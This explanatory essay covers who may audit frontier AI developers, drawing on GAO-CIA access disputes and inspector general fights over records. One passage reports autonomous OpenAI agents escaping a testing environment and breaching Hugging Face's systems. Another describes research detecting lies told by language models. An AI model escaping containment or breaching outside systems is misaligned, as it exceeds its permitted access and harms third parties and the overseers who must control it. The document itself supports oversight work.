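# Who gets to audit a frontier AI developer when jurisdictions overlap

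## What an audit access right is, and how it gets blocked

An auditor checks an organisation's claims about itself against evidence and reports the result to people who cannot check for themselves, such as a parliament, a regulator or shareholders. An audit access right is a legal or contractual right of access to the records, systems and staff the auditor needs. Auditors and governments have disputed the extent of these rights for decades. Similar disputes now surround frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because several bodies in different jurisdictions want access to the same few firms.

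*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier AI developer as third-party verification of the developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most of the difficulty is in getting that access. Suppose a developer announces that it tested a new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and found little to worry about. An outsider can read the announcement and try the product, but needs the developer's own files to learn how it ran the tests, or whether somebody toned down a bad result before publication. According to the paper, most outside assessment of AI still relies on public information and public products.

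### Why an audit depends on the body under audit

The audited body, meaning the agency or company whose records the auditor wants, usually holds nearly all the evidence about itself. Auditing standards therefore cover in detail how far auditors should trust what it hands over. American government auditors follow *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, which is published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Its part on evidence, GAO's *Requirements*, generally treats direct inspection as more reliable than indirect evidence, original documents as more reliable than copies, and a knowledgeable outsider as more reliable than managers with an interest in the result. When officials of the audited body supply information, auditors should find out how those officials checked it, and may have to test it themselves. An auditor who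 is refused access has to rely on less reliable evidence, such as officials' answers about records the auditor could otherwise have inspected.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured something close to this effect for AI. They trained 1,500 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and simulated a developer that sometimes passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. They used a second neural network as the auditor, to distinguish honest reports from false ones. Access to the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output, was decisive. For estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access to the model. For detecting lies told by four large language models, access to one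 hidden layer was crucial, but access to further layers was not.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor who cannot get access to model internals may be able to bargain for more queries or computing power instead. But their results suggest that if the worry is that the developer is doctoring the evidence, more evidence of the same sort is a poor substitute for seeing the model's internals. The experiments are simulations, two of the three on small models, so they indicate a direction but give no figure that a legislator could copy into a statute.

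An AI auditor also has to examine more than the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adopts four categories of relevant information: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Structural information includes internal governance documents. Leaking them would embarrass the company slightly, but a governance audit without them is superficial. Technical information carries the highest security risk, but an auditor who cannot see it can give no assurance about the model itself. Between those extremes, an auditor with restricted access may be able to confirm what a safety policy is meant to do but not whether it works.

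### Remit, access, enforcement and publication

Audit laws often fail to distinguish four things, though each can exist without the others. Remit is what the auditor may examine. Access is what the auditor may see while examining it. Enforcement is what happens if the audited body refuses, such as a lawsuit, a fine or a ban from a market. Publication is what the auditor may say afterwards, and to whom.

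The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), from the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), is a common statement of what national audit offices need. INTOSAI's congress endorsed the original text in 2007. Separate principles cover a broad mandate, "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to all necessary documents, the right to report, and the freedom to decide what to publish and when. Sanctions have no principle of their own and are mentioned only in a line about auditors' freedom to enforce their decisions "where the application of sanctions is part of their mandate". The access principle refers to "adequate powers" to obtain documents but does not specify them. INTOSAI also concedes that no audit office meets all of the declaration's detailed provisions.

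An auditor can thus have a broad remit and a clear right of access and still depend on the audited body's goodwill. Other auditors can see all the records but aren't allowed to tell anyone what they contain.

A 2026 review of OpenAI was limited in several of these ways. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's statute on frontier developers, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the reporting duty covers only a narrow class of events involving death,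 bodily injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

A company that grants an auditor access may still try to restrict what the auditor publishes. In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, another frontier developer, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

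Government auditors' standard response to both kinds of obstruction is to disclose them. Under *Report Content* in GAO's Yellow Book, auditors should report significant constraints on their work, including denials of access to records or people and excessive delays in granting it. In this statement, called a scope limitation, the auditor records what it could not see and what it therefore cannot conclude. The disclosure does some damage to the audited body's reputation. It does not force the body to grant access, but it keeps readers from mistaking a limited audit for a thorough one that found no problems.

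### Three grounds of refusal

Audited bodies that refuse records tend to rely on an other-channel claim, a sensitive-information claim or a carve-out, sometimes on several together.

An other-channel claim is the argument that a different overseer already covers the matter, so this auditor need not or may not see the records. In an invented example, a transport ministry tells the national auditor that the railway inspectorate already checks its safety files. The argument has some merit, since duplicate audits cost money and take staff time. But two overseers of the same subject may ask different questions. The inspectorate may check that the brakes work without checking whether the ministry paid twice for them, which is what the auditor wants to know. The strength of the claim depends largely on whether the other overseer actually examines the disputed records and is allowed to pass on what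 it finds.

A sensitive-information claim is the argument that secrecy, security, privacy or trade-secret rules bar disclosure to the auditor. For example, a public hospital might refuse to release its admission logs because they contain patients' names. The risk is real for AI developers. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with only ordinary query access extracted training data from a model or distilled it (used its outputs to train a copy). Reuters' sources also worried that an evaluator who works inside one laboratory might take its methods to a rival.

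The main dispute is whether sensitivity justifies refusing access or only taking precautions. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems, under strict terms. Government practice also points toward precautions. GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information* says that auditors who leave something out of a public report should disclose the omission and the reason for it, and that they may put the sensitive part in a separate report for a restricted readership. This rule covers publication and assumes the auditor has already seen the material, so it doesn't address a developer's fear that the auditor's own security is too weak for access to be safe. It also doesn't settle who decides what is sensitive. What laboratories regard as crucial intellectual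 property can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, as another of Reuters' sources observed, and this leads to arguments and redactions.

A carve-out is a provision that removes a subject, a record type or an institution from an auditor's reach. For example, a hypothetical statute might let the auditor examine every public body except the central bank. Because the legislature or the contract's drafters set the limit in advance, the audited body can refuse access by citing the text. Disputes are then about how wide the exception is. A carve-out for "monetary policy" might or might not protect the bank's spending on a new headquarters.

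### Who now seeks access to frontier developers

Illinois has enacted a law requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers, and California and Virginia have related measures (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). US federal bodies deal with developers under a voluntary White House security framework, whose text was still unpublished when *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on a campaign for its release. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government evaluation body that the think tank interface has recommended as an inspiration to EU member states. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have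 offered to let private evaluators in, and *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports the conditions that outside experts attached to the offer.

### Agencies and companies

Most of the historical refusals came from public agencies. A frontier developer is a private firm, but it can turn an auditor away by citing government secrecy or another regulator's authority.

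American telephone companies were in that position after news reports in 2006 alleged that they had given customers' calling records to the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, without warrants. State officials wanted to know whether the companies had broken state privacy law. The attorney general of New Jersey and utility commissioners in Vermont, Connecticut, Maine and Missouri issued subpoenas, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The federal government sued to block them, relying on the Supremacy Clause, the constitutional rule that federal law overrides state law, according to a 2009 order in the combined litigation from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

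State regulators reacted differently to the pressure. Connecticut's regulator concluded in a draft decision that it had jurisdiction despite the federal objections, according to Claims Journal (2007). The Oregon Public Utility Commission suspended its own inquiry for six months so the courts could decide whether national security left any room for a state investigation.

Congress then barred states from investigating a communications provider's alleged assistance to an intelligence agency, requiring disclosure of information about it, or imposing administrative sanctions for it. The bar applies to investigations pending on or begun after 10 July 2008. Congress had turned a secrecy claim that courts were still considering into a statutory exemption for private companies. There may be no comparable provision for AI, but the episode shows how one government can close a private firm's records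 to another.

A milder version of the problem has already occurred in AI. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after the US Department of Commerce issued an order on national security grounds, and users in Europe were among those who lost access, as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported. That dispute was about users rather than auditors, but under a similar order a developer could easily tell a foreign regulator that American law forbids it to open a model for inspection.

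The older cases are still informative because the auditor faces the same problem. Someone else holds the evidence, knows more than the auditor about what it contains, and can give a respectable reason for withholding it. Some of the historical refusals also involved private businesses rather than agencies. American inspectors, for example, spent years trying to examine audit firms in China that were subject to the Chinese government's secrecy rules.

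The comparison can mislead in several ways. A national auditor and the agency it audits usually answer to the same legislature, which can cut the agency's budget or rewrite the auditor's statute. A developer answers to its owners, and its overseers may be on different continents with no common superior. The law generally assigns an agency its auditor, while Brundage and colleagues found that developers grant non-public access mostly through bespoke contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. But a regulator can fine a developer or shut it out of a market, which gives the developer something to lose that an agency such as a defence ministry does not have. The comparison should therefore be a better guide to which arguments auditors will meet than to how much pressure it takes to overcome them.

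### What to ask of each case

These disputes vary widely, but five questions make them comparable. The first is who refused, which isn't always the holder of the records. In the telephone cases, the federal government resisted on the carriers' behalf. The second is whether the ground for refusal was another channel, sensitivity or a carve-out. The third is who decided whether that ground was good. It matters whether this was a judge, a legislature or the audited body's own lawyers. The fourth is what consequences the refusing body faced. The fifth is whether the dispute ended with the auditor getting the records, a compromise over who could see them, a new law, or the auditor no longer asking.

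## The GAO and the CIA, 1947 to today

GAO stopped auditing the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the main American foreign intelligence service, in 1962. GAO had a legal right to most of the agency's records then and still does. The CIA has sometimes cited secrecy, and it can rely on an exemption for part of its spending. But its main argument has been an other-channel claim, that GAO may not oversee intelligence because two committees of Congress already do.

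### From voucher audits to withdrawal

After the National Security Act of 1947 established the CIA, GAO began auditing the agency's vouchered expenditures, meaning payments supported by ordinary paperwork. *Observations on GAO Access to Information on CIA Programs and Activities* (Hinton, 2001) gives the fullest account of what followed, but it was written by a GAO managing director and so represents one side of the dispute. In the late 1950s GAO proposed to also review whether CIA programmes were efficient, economical and effective. The CIA's director agreed but set limits on what the auditors could see, which GAO accepted in October 1959.

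The compromise lasted nineteen months. In May 1961 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, concluded that the CIA was not providing enough information for comprehensive reviews and announced plans to stop. A year of correspondence followed. In July 1962 the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, which then shared responsibility for the CIA, agreed that GAO should withdraw if it could not get sufficient access. GAO ended all its CIA audits, including the voucher work.

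GAO had little leverage. A 1921 statute required departments to give it information, but Congress did not let it sue for records until 1980, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*. Withdrawal was defensible, since an audit office that stays on under such conditions puts its name to reviews it cannot do properly. But it left GAO with nobody inside the CIA. By contrast, GAO had kept resident auditors at the National Security Agency (NSA) since 1955, and they were still there when Akaka (2006), in *Statement on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, asked the Senate to reaffirm GAO's authority over the intelligence agencies.

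### A right that GAO cannot always enforce

Section 716(a) of title 31 of the U.S. Code gives GAO its right of access. Every agency must give the Comptroller General required information about its "duties, powers, activities, organization, and financial transactions", and the Comptroller General may inspect the agency's records to get it. In 2017 Congress added a paragraph confirming that GAO may sue for records, years after a court dismissed GAO's suit in *Walker v. Cheney*.

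Under the U.S. Code, if an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can write to its head, who has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and why. GAO may then report the matter to the President, the Attorney General, the White House budget director, the agency head and Congress. After another 20 days, GAO can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can punish disobedience of its order as contempt.

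Section 716(d) bars that lawsuit for three kinds of record:

- records related to activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence;
- records that a statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO, whether by leaving the agency no discretion, by setting particular criteria for withholding or by referring to particular types of record;
- records that the President or the budget director certifies in time. The certificate must state that the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement would cover the record, and that disclosure could reasonably be expected to "impair substantially the operations of the Government".

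The President and the budget director cannot delegate the certificate and must explain it fully. The President can designate an intelligence activity without such an explanation, and GAO then cannot sue for any record related to it, even a routine one.

Hinton stressed that these limits restrict GAO's ability to sue but not its basic right of access under section 716(a), so an agency that withholds a designated intelligence record may be breaking the law even though GAO cannot take it to court.

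GAO has no right to audit the CIA's "unvouchered" spending. The CIA's director may spend money on objects of a "confidential, extraordinary, or emergency nature" and account for it with only a signed certificate. GAO can audit many unvouchered accounts elsewhere in government, but the law exempts these CIA payments and lets the President exempt other sensitive intelligence transactions. The intelligence committees may review them. Hinton accepted this exemption and noted that it covers only part of the CIA's funding.

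The CIA also has a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources and methods from unauthorised disclosure. GAO answers that section 716(a) authorises disclosure to GAO. GAO staff must keep a record as confidential as the agency does, and they face the same statutory penalties for leaking it.

### The exclusivity argument

The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House created its own in 1977, long after GAO had stopped auditing the CIA. A 1980 law, then codified at section 413 of title 50, required the President to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The CIA maintained that Congress meant these committees to be its only overseers.

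In 1987, after the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and covert funding for Nicaraguan rebels, Senator John Glenn introduced a bill to clarify GAO's authority to audit the CIA. Representative Leon Panetta, who later ran the CIA, introduced another, according to McClanahan's *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (2022). Neither bill became law.

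The following year GAO opened a case study of Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, to learn how American agencies had developed information about his alleged crimes and what part that information had played in policy. GAO's representatives said they were interested in intelligence files, law enforcement files and internal deliberations, and the White House complained in a statement that GAO had declined to narrow this very broad request (Reagan Library, 1988). The National Security Council asked the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions bind executive agencies in practice, whether the administration could refuse.

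OLC said it could, for two reasons. The Justice Department's *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988) starts from GAO's power to evaluate a "program or activity the Government carries out under existing law". OLC read "existing law" to mean statutes. It argued that foreign policy is largely the President's own constitutional responsibility, so GAO had no authority to examine it.

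OLC's other argument, based on the legislative history of section 413, was that the law set out the exclusive system for congressional oversight of intelligence. President Carter had called it a "comprehensive system" of oversight when he signed it. Senators had spoken of simplifying a system in which seven committees received intelligence reports, and a Senate report said the law would limit reporting to two. OLC concluded that the law barred GAO from access to intelligence information, and that section 413 allowed the administration to withhold any that GAO wanted for the Noriega study. In a footnote, it added that if GAO went to court, a certificate from the President or the budget director would stop the case.

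GAO answered both arguments in 1989, after the Justice Department used them to block another review. Congress had asked GAO to check whether agencies had complied properly with congressional requests for Iran-Contra documents. In a letter to the department, GAO (1989) maintained that it could review almost any activity carried on under existing law, including answering a request from Congress. It also said the review concerned the process agencies used to answer the requests and did not require confidential intelligence. But it told the committees that it could not complete the work.

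GAO later answered the exclusivity argument more directly. In a 2006 audit report, quoted in POGO's *The Director of National Intelligence is "beyond the GAO's purview"*, GAO wrote that neither section 413 nor its legislative history states that the committees are the exclusive mechanism for overseeing intelligence.

GAO has a much stronger case than OLC on the statutory text. Section 413 specifies whom the President must inform, but it does not make those recipients the only ones allowed to request information. None of the passages that OLC quotes from the 1980 legislative record mentions GAO. In April 1980, six months before Carter signed the oversight law, Congress gave GAO the power to sue for records but withheld that power for designated intelligence activities. That exception would have little purpose if GAO had no right to such records. OLC's reading requires the October law to have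 cancelled part of the April law without mentioning it, and American courts are reluctant to read statutes that way.

The intelligence committees' charters also suggest that their oversight is not exclusive. A Congressional Research Service memorandum that Akaka placed in the record quotes a clause preserving other committees' authority to review intelligence activities that directly affect the subjects they oversee. Section 413 itself requires the intelligence committees to alert other committees to matters needing their attention. OLC cited Senator Jacob Javits's remarks as evidence of exclusivity, but he was one of two senators who had asked for that provision.

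OLC's argument from purpose is stronger. Congress wanted fewer people to handle intelligence secrets, and GAO works for committees across Congress. If any committee chairman could send auditors to collect what the chairman could not obtain directly, cutting the number of committees from seven to two would have achieved little. That is a good reason to keep auditors away from the names of agents or the details of an operation, but a poor one to keep them away from personnel management, which every agency has and which GAO said it wanted to examine.

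The NSA had GAO auditors on site even though section 413 covers it too. This doesn't settle whether GAO had a right to intelligence agencies' records, because an agency might volunteer records that it believes GAO can't demand. OLC's opinion was ambiguous about whether agencies could do so. OLC described GAO as "specifically precluded by statute" from intelligence information, but it also called section 413 authority for the administration "to decline" to provide it, which suggests that the administration had a choice. In practice, each agency chose how much auditing to accept, and one that refused could cite a legal opinion written by the executive branch's own lawyers.

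In 1994 the CIA's director tried to restrict GAO's intelligence work further, including its work at the Defense Department. GAO complained to members of Congress, and the two agencies began negotiating a written agreement on access. According to Hinton, they failed to reach one, and GAO decided to deal with the CIA case by case.

### What the CIA gave, restricted and refused

Hinton's 2001 testimony includes twelve examples of how that worked. GAO chose them from its recent reviews, so they show what the CIA refused but not how often.

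| What GAO was reviewing | Outcome | What the CIA did |
|---|---|---|
| The State Department's anthrax vaccinations | Given | Met auditors within two weeks and sent a written statement |
| US aid to Haiti's courts and police | Given | Met auditors within three weeks |
| Chemical and biological terrorism | Given | Opened documents and made analysts available |
| Counterdrug programmes | Given | Gave detailed briefings before auditors went abroad |
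| Balkan security | Given | Gave briefings and agreed to let one auditor see regular intelligence reports |
| Equal opportunity and staff discipline | Restricted | Let auditors take notes on personnel rules but withheld individual folders |
| Radio-frequency weapons | Restricted | Held one meeting and provided no documents on foreign research |
| Programmes to combat terrorism | Restricted | Let auditors read intelligence estimates and take notes |
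| Estimates of missile threats | Refused | Would not discuss the estimates or the process for producing them |
| Arrests of terrorists overseas | Refused | Would not meet auditors |
| Classified computer systems across government | Refused | Withheld basic information on their number and nature |
| Handling of intelligence in the President's executive office | Refused | Withheld forms showing that staff had clearances |

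Secrecy does not explain these results well. Many GAO staff held the high-level clearances needed to review intelligence, and Hinton testified that the refusals had nothing to do with how highly the material was classified. People with clearances must also need the information for their jobs, and the CIA might have argued that the auditors did not. But that would hardly explain how the CIA handled National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments that American intelligence agencies produce together. The CIA let auditors read some of these estimates, yet in the missile review it would not explain even its general process and criteria for writing them.

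Which committee made the request doesn't explain the pattern either. The House Armed Services Committee sponsored the Balkan review, in which the CIA helped, and co-sponsored the review of overseas arrests, in which the CIA refused to meet. Hinton offered the best predictor. The CIA cooperated when GAO wanted its opinion of a foreign threat, and became much less helpful when GAO's questions looked like oversight of the CIA. For both the computer systems and the clearance forms, the CIA said the information belonged to its congressional overseers.

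Other agencies treated similar material differently. The CIA withheld its folders on individual dismissals and disciplinary actions, but the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave GAO full access to theirs. Two departments gave GAO access to their staff and files for the review of terrorist arrests. In the missile review, officials at the Departments of Defense, State and Energy told GAO that the CIA had asked them not to cooperate.

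When an auditor cannot enforce a right, the audited body seems to treat each request as a favour and grant the ones that cause it no trouble. The auditor, with limited staff, then seems to stop opening reviews it may be unable to finish. Hinton said that GAO had not pressed the CIA harder because it had few congressional requests and limited resources, and added that the intelligence committees had generally not asked for such work. Some of this was probably circular, since a committee has little reason to request an audit that it expects the agency to block, and the lack of requests then makes the dispute look unimportant.

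### The exclusion spreads beyond the CIA

By 2006 GAO had turned this caution into a policy. *GAO Says It Will Forego Oversight of Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that GAO would not take on work relating directly to intelligence unless one of the two intelligence committees asked. GAO still claimed the authority to do such work but explained that "we lack the cooperation we need to get our job done".

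Meanwhile, agencies were applying the word "intelligence" to more of what they did. In 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to coordinate the intelligence agencies. When GAO reviewed how the government shared terrorism-related and sensitive but unclassified information, the DNI's office (ODNI) refused to comment on the recommendations, saying that intelligence activities were "beyond the GAO's purview". The watchdog group POGO published GAO's objection that it had reviewed procedures for sharing information across government, not intelligence activities.

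The FBI's case is more troubling because GAO lost access it once had. GAO had reviewed the bureau's counterterrorism programmes before 2004. Then the government moved many FBI counterterrorism positions into the intelligence budget, and the bureau told Senator Charles Grassley that parts of a review GAO proposed in 2009 would now be "intelligence oversight", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group. Moving the positions to a different budget might not have changed the work.

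The FBI relied on the Noriega opinion, then 22 years old. FAS's *GAO Access to Intel Obstructed by 1988 OLC Opinion* quotes a letter in which Gene Dodaro, the acting Comptroller General, blamed the opinion for a "broad negative impact" on what GAO could obtain, both from the bureau and from a number of other agencies. OLC had written it to address a single, unusually broad request about foreign policy.

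### Letting the intelligence director write the rule

In 2010 the House passed an intelligence bill with a section reaffirming GAO's authority, and the White House threatened a veto. FAS reported that leaders of the Senate intelligence committee yielded, while House Speaker Nancy Pelosi continued to insist on a GAO role. Dodaro told the committees that the agencies' resistance had impeded GAO's work for them and for others.

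Under the compromise statute, whose text FindLaw reproduces, the DNI must issue a written directive on GAO's access "in consultation with" the Comptroller General and can amend it at any time. GAO can attach comments when the directive goes to Congress, but it has no veto. The directive must also be consistent with both GAO's audit statutes and the National Security Act. The dispute was about how those laws fit together, so Congress had postponed it and in effect left the DNI, one of the parties, to decide it.

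The result was Intelligence Community Directive 114, which took effect on 30 June 2011. ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) commits agencies to cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible". Agencies may not refuse categorically, or withhold information solely because the national intelligence budget pays for the programme, the reason the FBI had given. When they cannot provide a particular record, they must look for alternatives, and they must justify denials in writing.

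The directive has large exceptions. Agencies may not give GAO information on sources and methods or covert action. They should generally withhold information within the intelligence committees' purview if GAO wants it to review "core national intelligence capabilities and activities". That phrase covers collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations and intelligence funding. GAO still has no access to the unvouchered accounts under the directive, and the head of each agency decides what to release.

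Some requests in Hinton's testimony would probably fare better under these rules. The clearance forms and the count of classified computers look like information about running a government-wide programme, which agencies should now generally provide. But the missile review concerned analysis and analytical techniques, which are central to intelligence work. The CIA could refuse it again and cite the directive, which turned a practice contested in 2001 into an official rule for such work.

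Dodaro welcomed the presumption of cooperation but feared that agencies would interpret "core" broadly, according to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*. A congressional official told FAS that the directive left GAO better off, though it was unclear by how much.

The CIA issued its own regulation, AR 13-5, in October 2011, and it partly confirms Dodaro's fear. The passage that McClanahan quotes lists much the same forbidden subjects as the directive, but it omits the qualifier "core" and includes intelligence "budgets or funding" and "capabilities related to national intelligence activities".

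AR 13-5 also covers requests that GAO makes on behalf of an intelligence committee. In those cases the CIA leaves the prohibited information out of its answer to GAO, notifies GAO that the omitted material will go directly to the committee, and sends it there in a separate response.

AR 13-5 goes much further than the CIA's earlier argument that GAO should leave intelligence to the committees. Under AR 13-5, even a committee that chooses GAO to do the work cannot get GAO's auditors access to the records. Congress still obtains the information, but it may lose the audit, because someone has to test the documents and compare them with other evidence. McClanahan, who directs a public-interest law firm and wants Congress to affirm GAO's authority, notes that GAO has more employees with top-level intelligence clearances than the two committees have staff.

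### The position in 2025 and 2026

McClanahan's claim that the directive leaves GAO with "basically nothing" is too strong. GAO's *Director of National Intelligence*, a status report from September 2026, counts 139 recommendations to the DNI since July 2011, the month after the directive took effect. They deal with workforce management, personnel vetting, facilities and the management of the intelligence enterprise. GAO's *Service Member Rights* (May 2026) covered guidance on reemployment protections at all 18 intelligence agencies and offices, including the CIA.

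GAO also works on some secret subjects. In July 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) drew the acting DNI's attention to six recommendations, four of them sensitive or classified, on matters including counterterrorism and the oversight of business systems. However, these recommendations were for the DNI's office, so they provide little evidence of how freely the CIA now shares its files.

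Gaining access has not made GAO especially persuasive. By September 2026, ODNI had implemented 76 of GAO's 139 recommendations, and 57 remained open. On GAO's standard measure, the share of recommendations implemented five years after GAO made them, ODNI's rate was 48 percent, compared with 77 percent across government. In its 2025 list, GAO could not state ODNI's position on 37 open recommendations.

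Delay can limit GAO's access even when an agency never refuses a request. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) examined three GAO reviews that required highly sensitive Defense Department information. In all three, officials took between 10 and 23 months to provide it, partly because the department requires internal coordination and approvals before release. GAO was satisfied with the department's handling of less sensitive requests. The 20-day deadline in section 716 applies only after the Comptroller General makes a formal written request to the head of the agency, and GAO has little reason to make one while an official keeps promising an answer.

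Congress has left the 2010 compromise in place. Under a 2026 release of the Code, which PolicyRisk reproduces, the DNI still writes the rule on GAO's access. Dodaro told House appropriators in 2018 that further support from Congress would help, and in 2020 that GAO's position had not changed over the previous year. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes no change to GAO's access in the bill's titles on the DNI, the CIA and the wider intelligence community.

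The same bill would set up a three-year pilot in which an NSA centre helps share intelligence and threat information with frontier AI developers. GAO can subpoena a company's records when a law or an agreement gives it access to them, but section 716(d) bars both subpoenas and lawsuits against agencies for records of designated intelligence activities. GAO might therefore be unable to compel a developer to hand over files on its exchanges with the NSA, even where GAO had a right to see them.

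## Inspectors general and the Justice Department's legal opinions, 2010–2021

Unlike GAO, an inspector general works inside a federal agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 set up these offices across much of the government. Section 6(a)(1) gave each office access to "all records" of its agency that relate to the programmes it oversees. This appears to be a stronger position than GAO had at the CIA. In 2010, however, lawyers at the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, began to argue that "all records" did not cover some of the bureau's most sensitive files. The law had not changed, and the dispute lasted until Congress amended it in December 2016.

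### Twenty years of access, then a new reading

Congress extended the 1978 Act to the Justice Department in 1988. Horowitz (2015), the department's inspector general, testified in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight* that nobody in the department had questioned his office's legal right to records before 2010. The office had used some of the department's most secret material to review the case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, and the surveillance programme that President Bush started after the September 11 attacks. Two attorneys general had widened the office's remit to cover the FBI and every other law enforcement body in the department, and Congress wrote that remit into law in 2003.

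In 2010 and 2011 FBI lawyers concluded that the inspector general should not have three kinds of record, each protected by its own secrecy law. These were material from grand juries, the panels of citizens that decide in secret whether to charge a suspect; the content of wiretapped communications; and credit information, meaning bank and consumer details obtained with national security letters. The FBI sends these written demands to companies in intelligence investigations, often without the customer's knowledge. The lawyers also identified about ten other categories that the FBI might have to withhold, including medical records, communications with lawyers and information about sources.

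Horowitz listed nine reviews and investigations in which his office then had trouble getting records. They included a review of the FBI's use of national security letters, a review of what agencies had told each other before the Boston Marathon bombing, and two investigations into whether the FBI had retaliated against whistleblowers. The office eventually got the records it needed in all nine, but this sometimes took months, and Horowitz usually had to appeal in person to the head of the component or to the department's leaders.

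The department's leaders had also introduced a rule that the inspector general could see the three kinds of record only with permission from the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General, who could give it if they found that the review would help them do their jobs. They gave it every time the question arose, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *180 Day Report to Congress on the Impact of Section 218* (2015). The rule was still a poor fit for an inspector general, because some of the reviews most worth doing are ones that an agency's leaders would rather not have.

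The department asked OLC to settle the legal question in 2011, withdrew the request in 2012 and asked again in May 2014. OLC answered fourteen months later. The approval rule stayed in force in the meantime, so in practice the department treated the FBI's reading as correct before anyone had ruled on it.

### A spending rule that worked on one agency

In August 2014, 47 inspectors general complained to Congress about obstruction at several agencies. Congress responded in December with a rider (a condition attached to funding) in section 218 of the Justice Department's 2015 spending law. It barred the department from spending funds to deny its inspector general timely access to records, "unless in accordance with an express limitation of section 6(a)" of the 1978 Act. The inspector general had to report any violation to the appropriations committees within five days.

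The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), another part of the Justice Department, had been withholding an email about its confidential sources and parts of some material about its subpoenas. It agreed to produce both within days of Horowitz telling its leaders about the rider. The FBI kept to its position, and between February and March 2015 the inspector general sent Congress four letters reporting violations. The letters covered five reviews, including one of the FBI's use of bulk telephone records. The bureau then raised further objections about information that could identify its sources and about "bulk sensitive counterintelligence information".

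In April 2015 the acting Deputy Attorney General, Sally Yates, introduced a faster procedure. The inspector general would tell her office in advance that a review was likely to need protected records. Her office would decide whether the review qualified, and if it did, the FBI would hand over the records. The inspector general replied that this might save time but still required permission. By mid-June the FBI had supplied the outstanding documents in four of the five reviews, with some passages blacked out. The department had meanwhile asked Congress to drop section 218 from the next year's spending law, saying that it would work on clearer legislation, but four months later it had not sent the inspector general a proposal.

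### How OLC read "all records"

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issued *The Department of Justice Inspector General's Access to Information* on 20 July 2015. The opinion starts with the secrecy laws, because there would be no conflict if their exceptions let the department share everything the inspector general wanted. OLC read those exceptions broadly.

| Record | When OLC said the department could share it | Who could share it |
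|---|---|---|
| Wiretap material | When it could help the inspector general or the official sharing it with duties related to law enforcement | Any investigative or law enforcement officer |
| Grand jury material | When a prosecutor decided that sharing it could help the prosecutor enforce federal criminal law | A prosecutor, or someone the prosecutor authorised |
| Credit information from national security letters | When it could help in approving or conducting foreign counterintelligence investigations | Any FBI employee |

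OLC counted supervising law enforcement as part of law enforcement, so a broad review of how the FBI ran a criminal programme could qualify for the exceptions, because department leaders could use its findings to supervise the bureau. The exceptions did not cover work with little or no connection to these purposes, such as a routine financial audit or most investigations of the department's civil work.

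The inspector general's lawyers also argued that they could receive grand jury material themselves, as "attorneys for the government". OLC disagreed. The 1978 Act forbids an agency to give its inspector general operating duties, so the Attorney General could not assign those lawyers to prosecute anyone. Lawyers in the Office of Professional Responsibility, the department's internal affairs unit, could in principle be assigned to prosecute and so could see the material, though Horowitz knew of none who had prosecuted a case while working there. The result was perverse because Congress had kept operating duties away from inspectors general to protect their independence, and OLC used that separation to justify giving them less access than an internal unit had.

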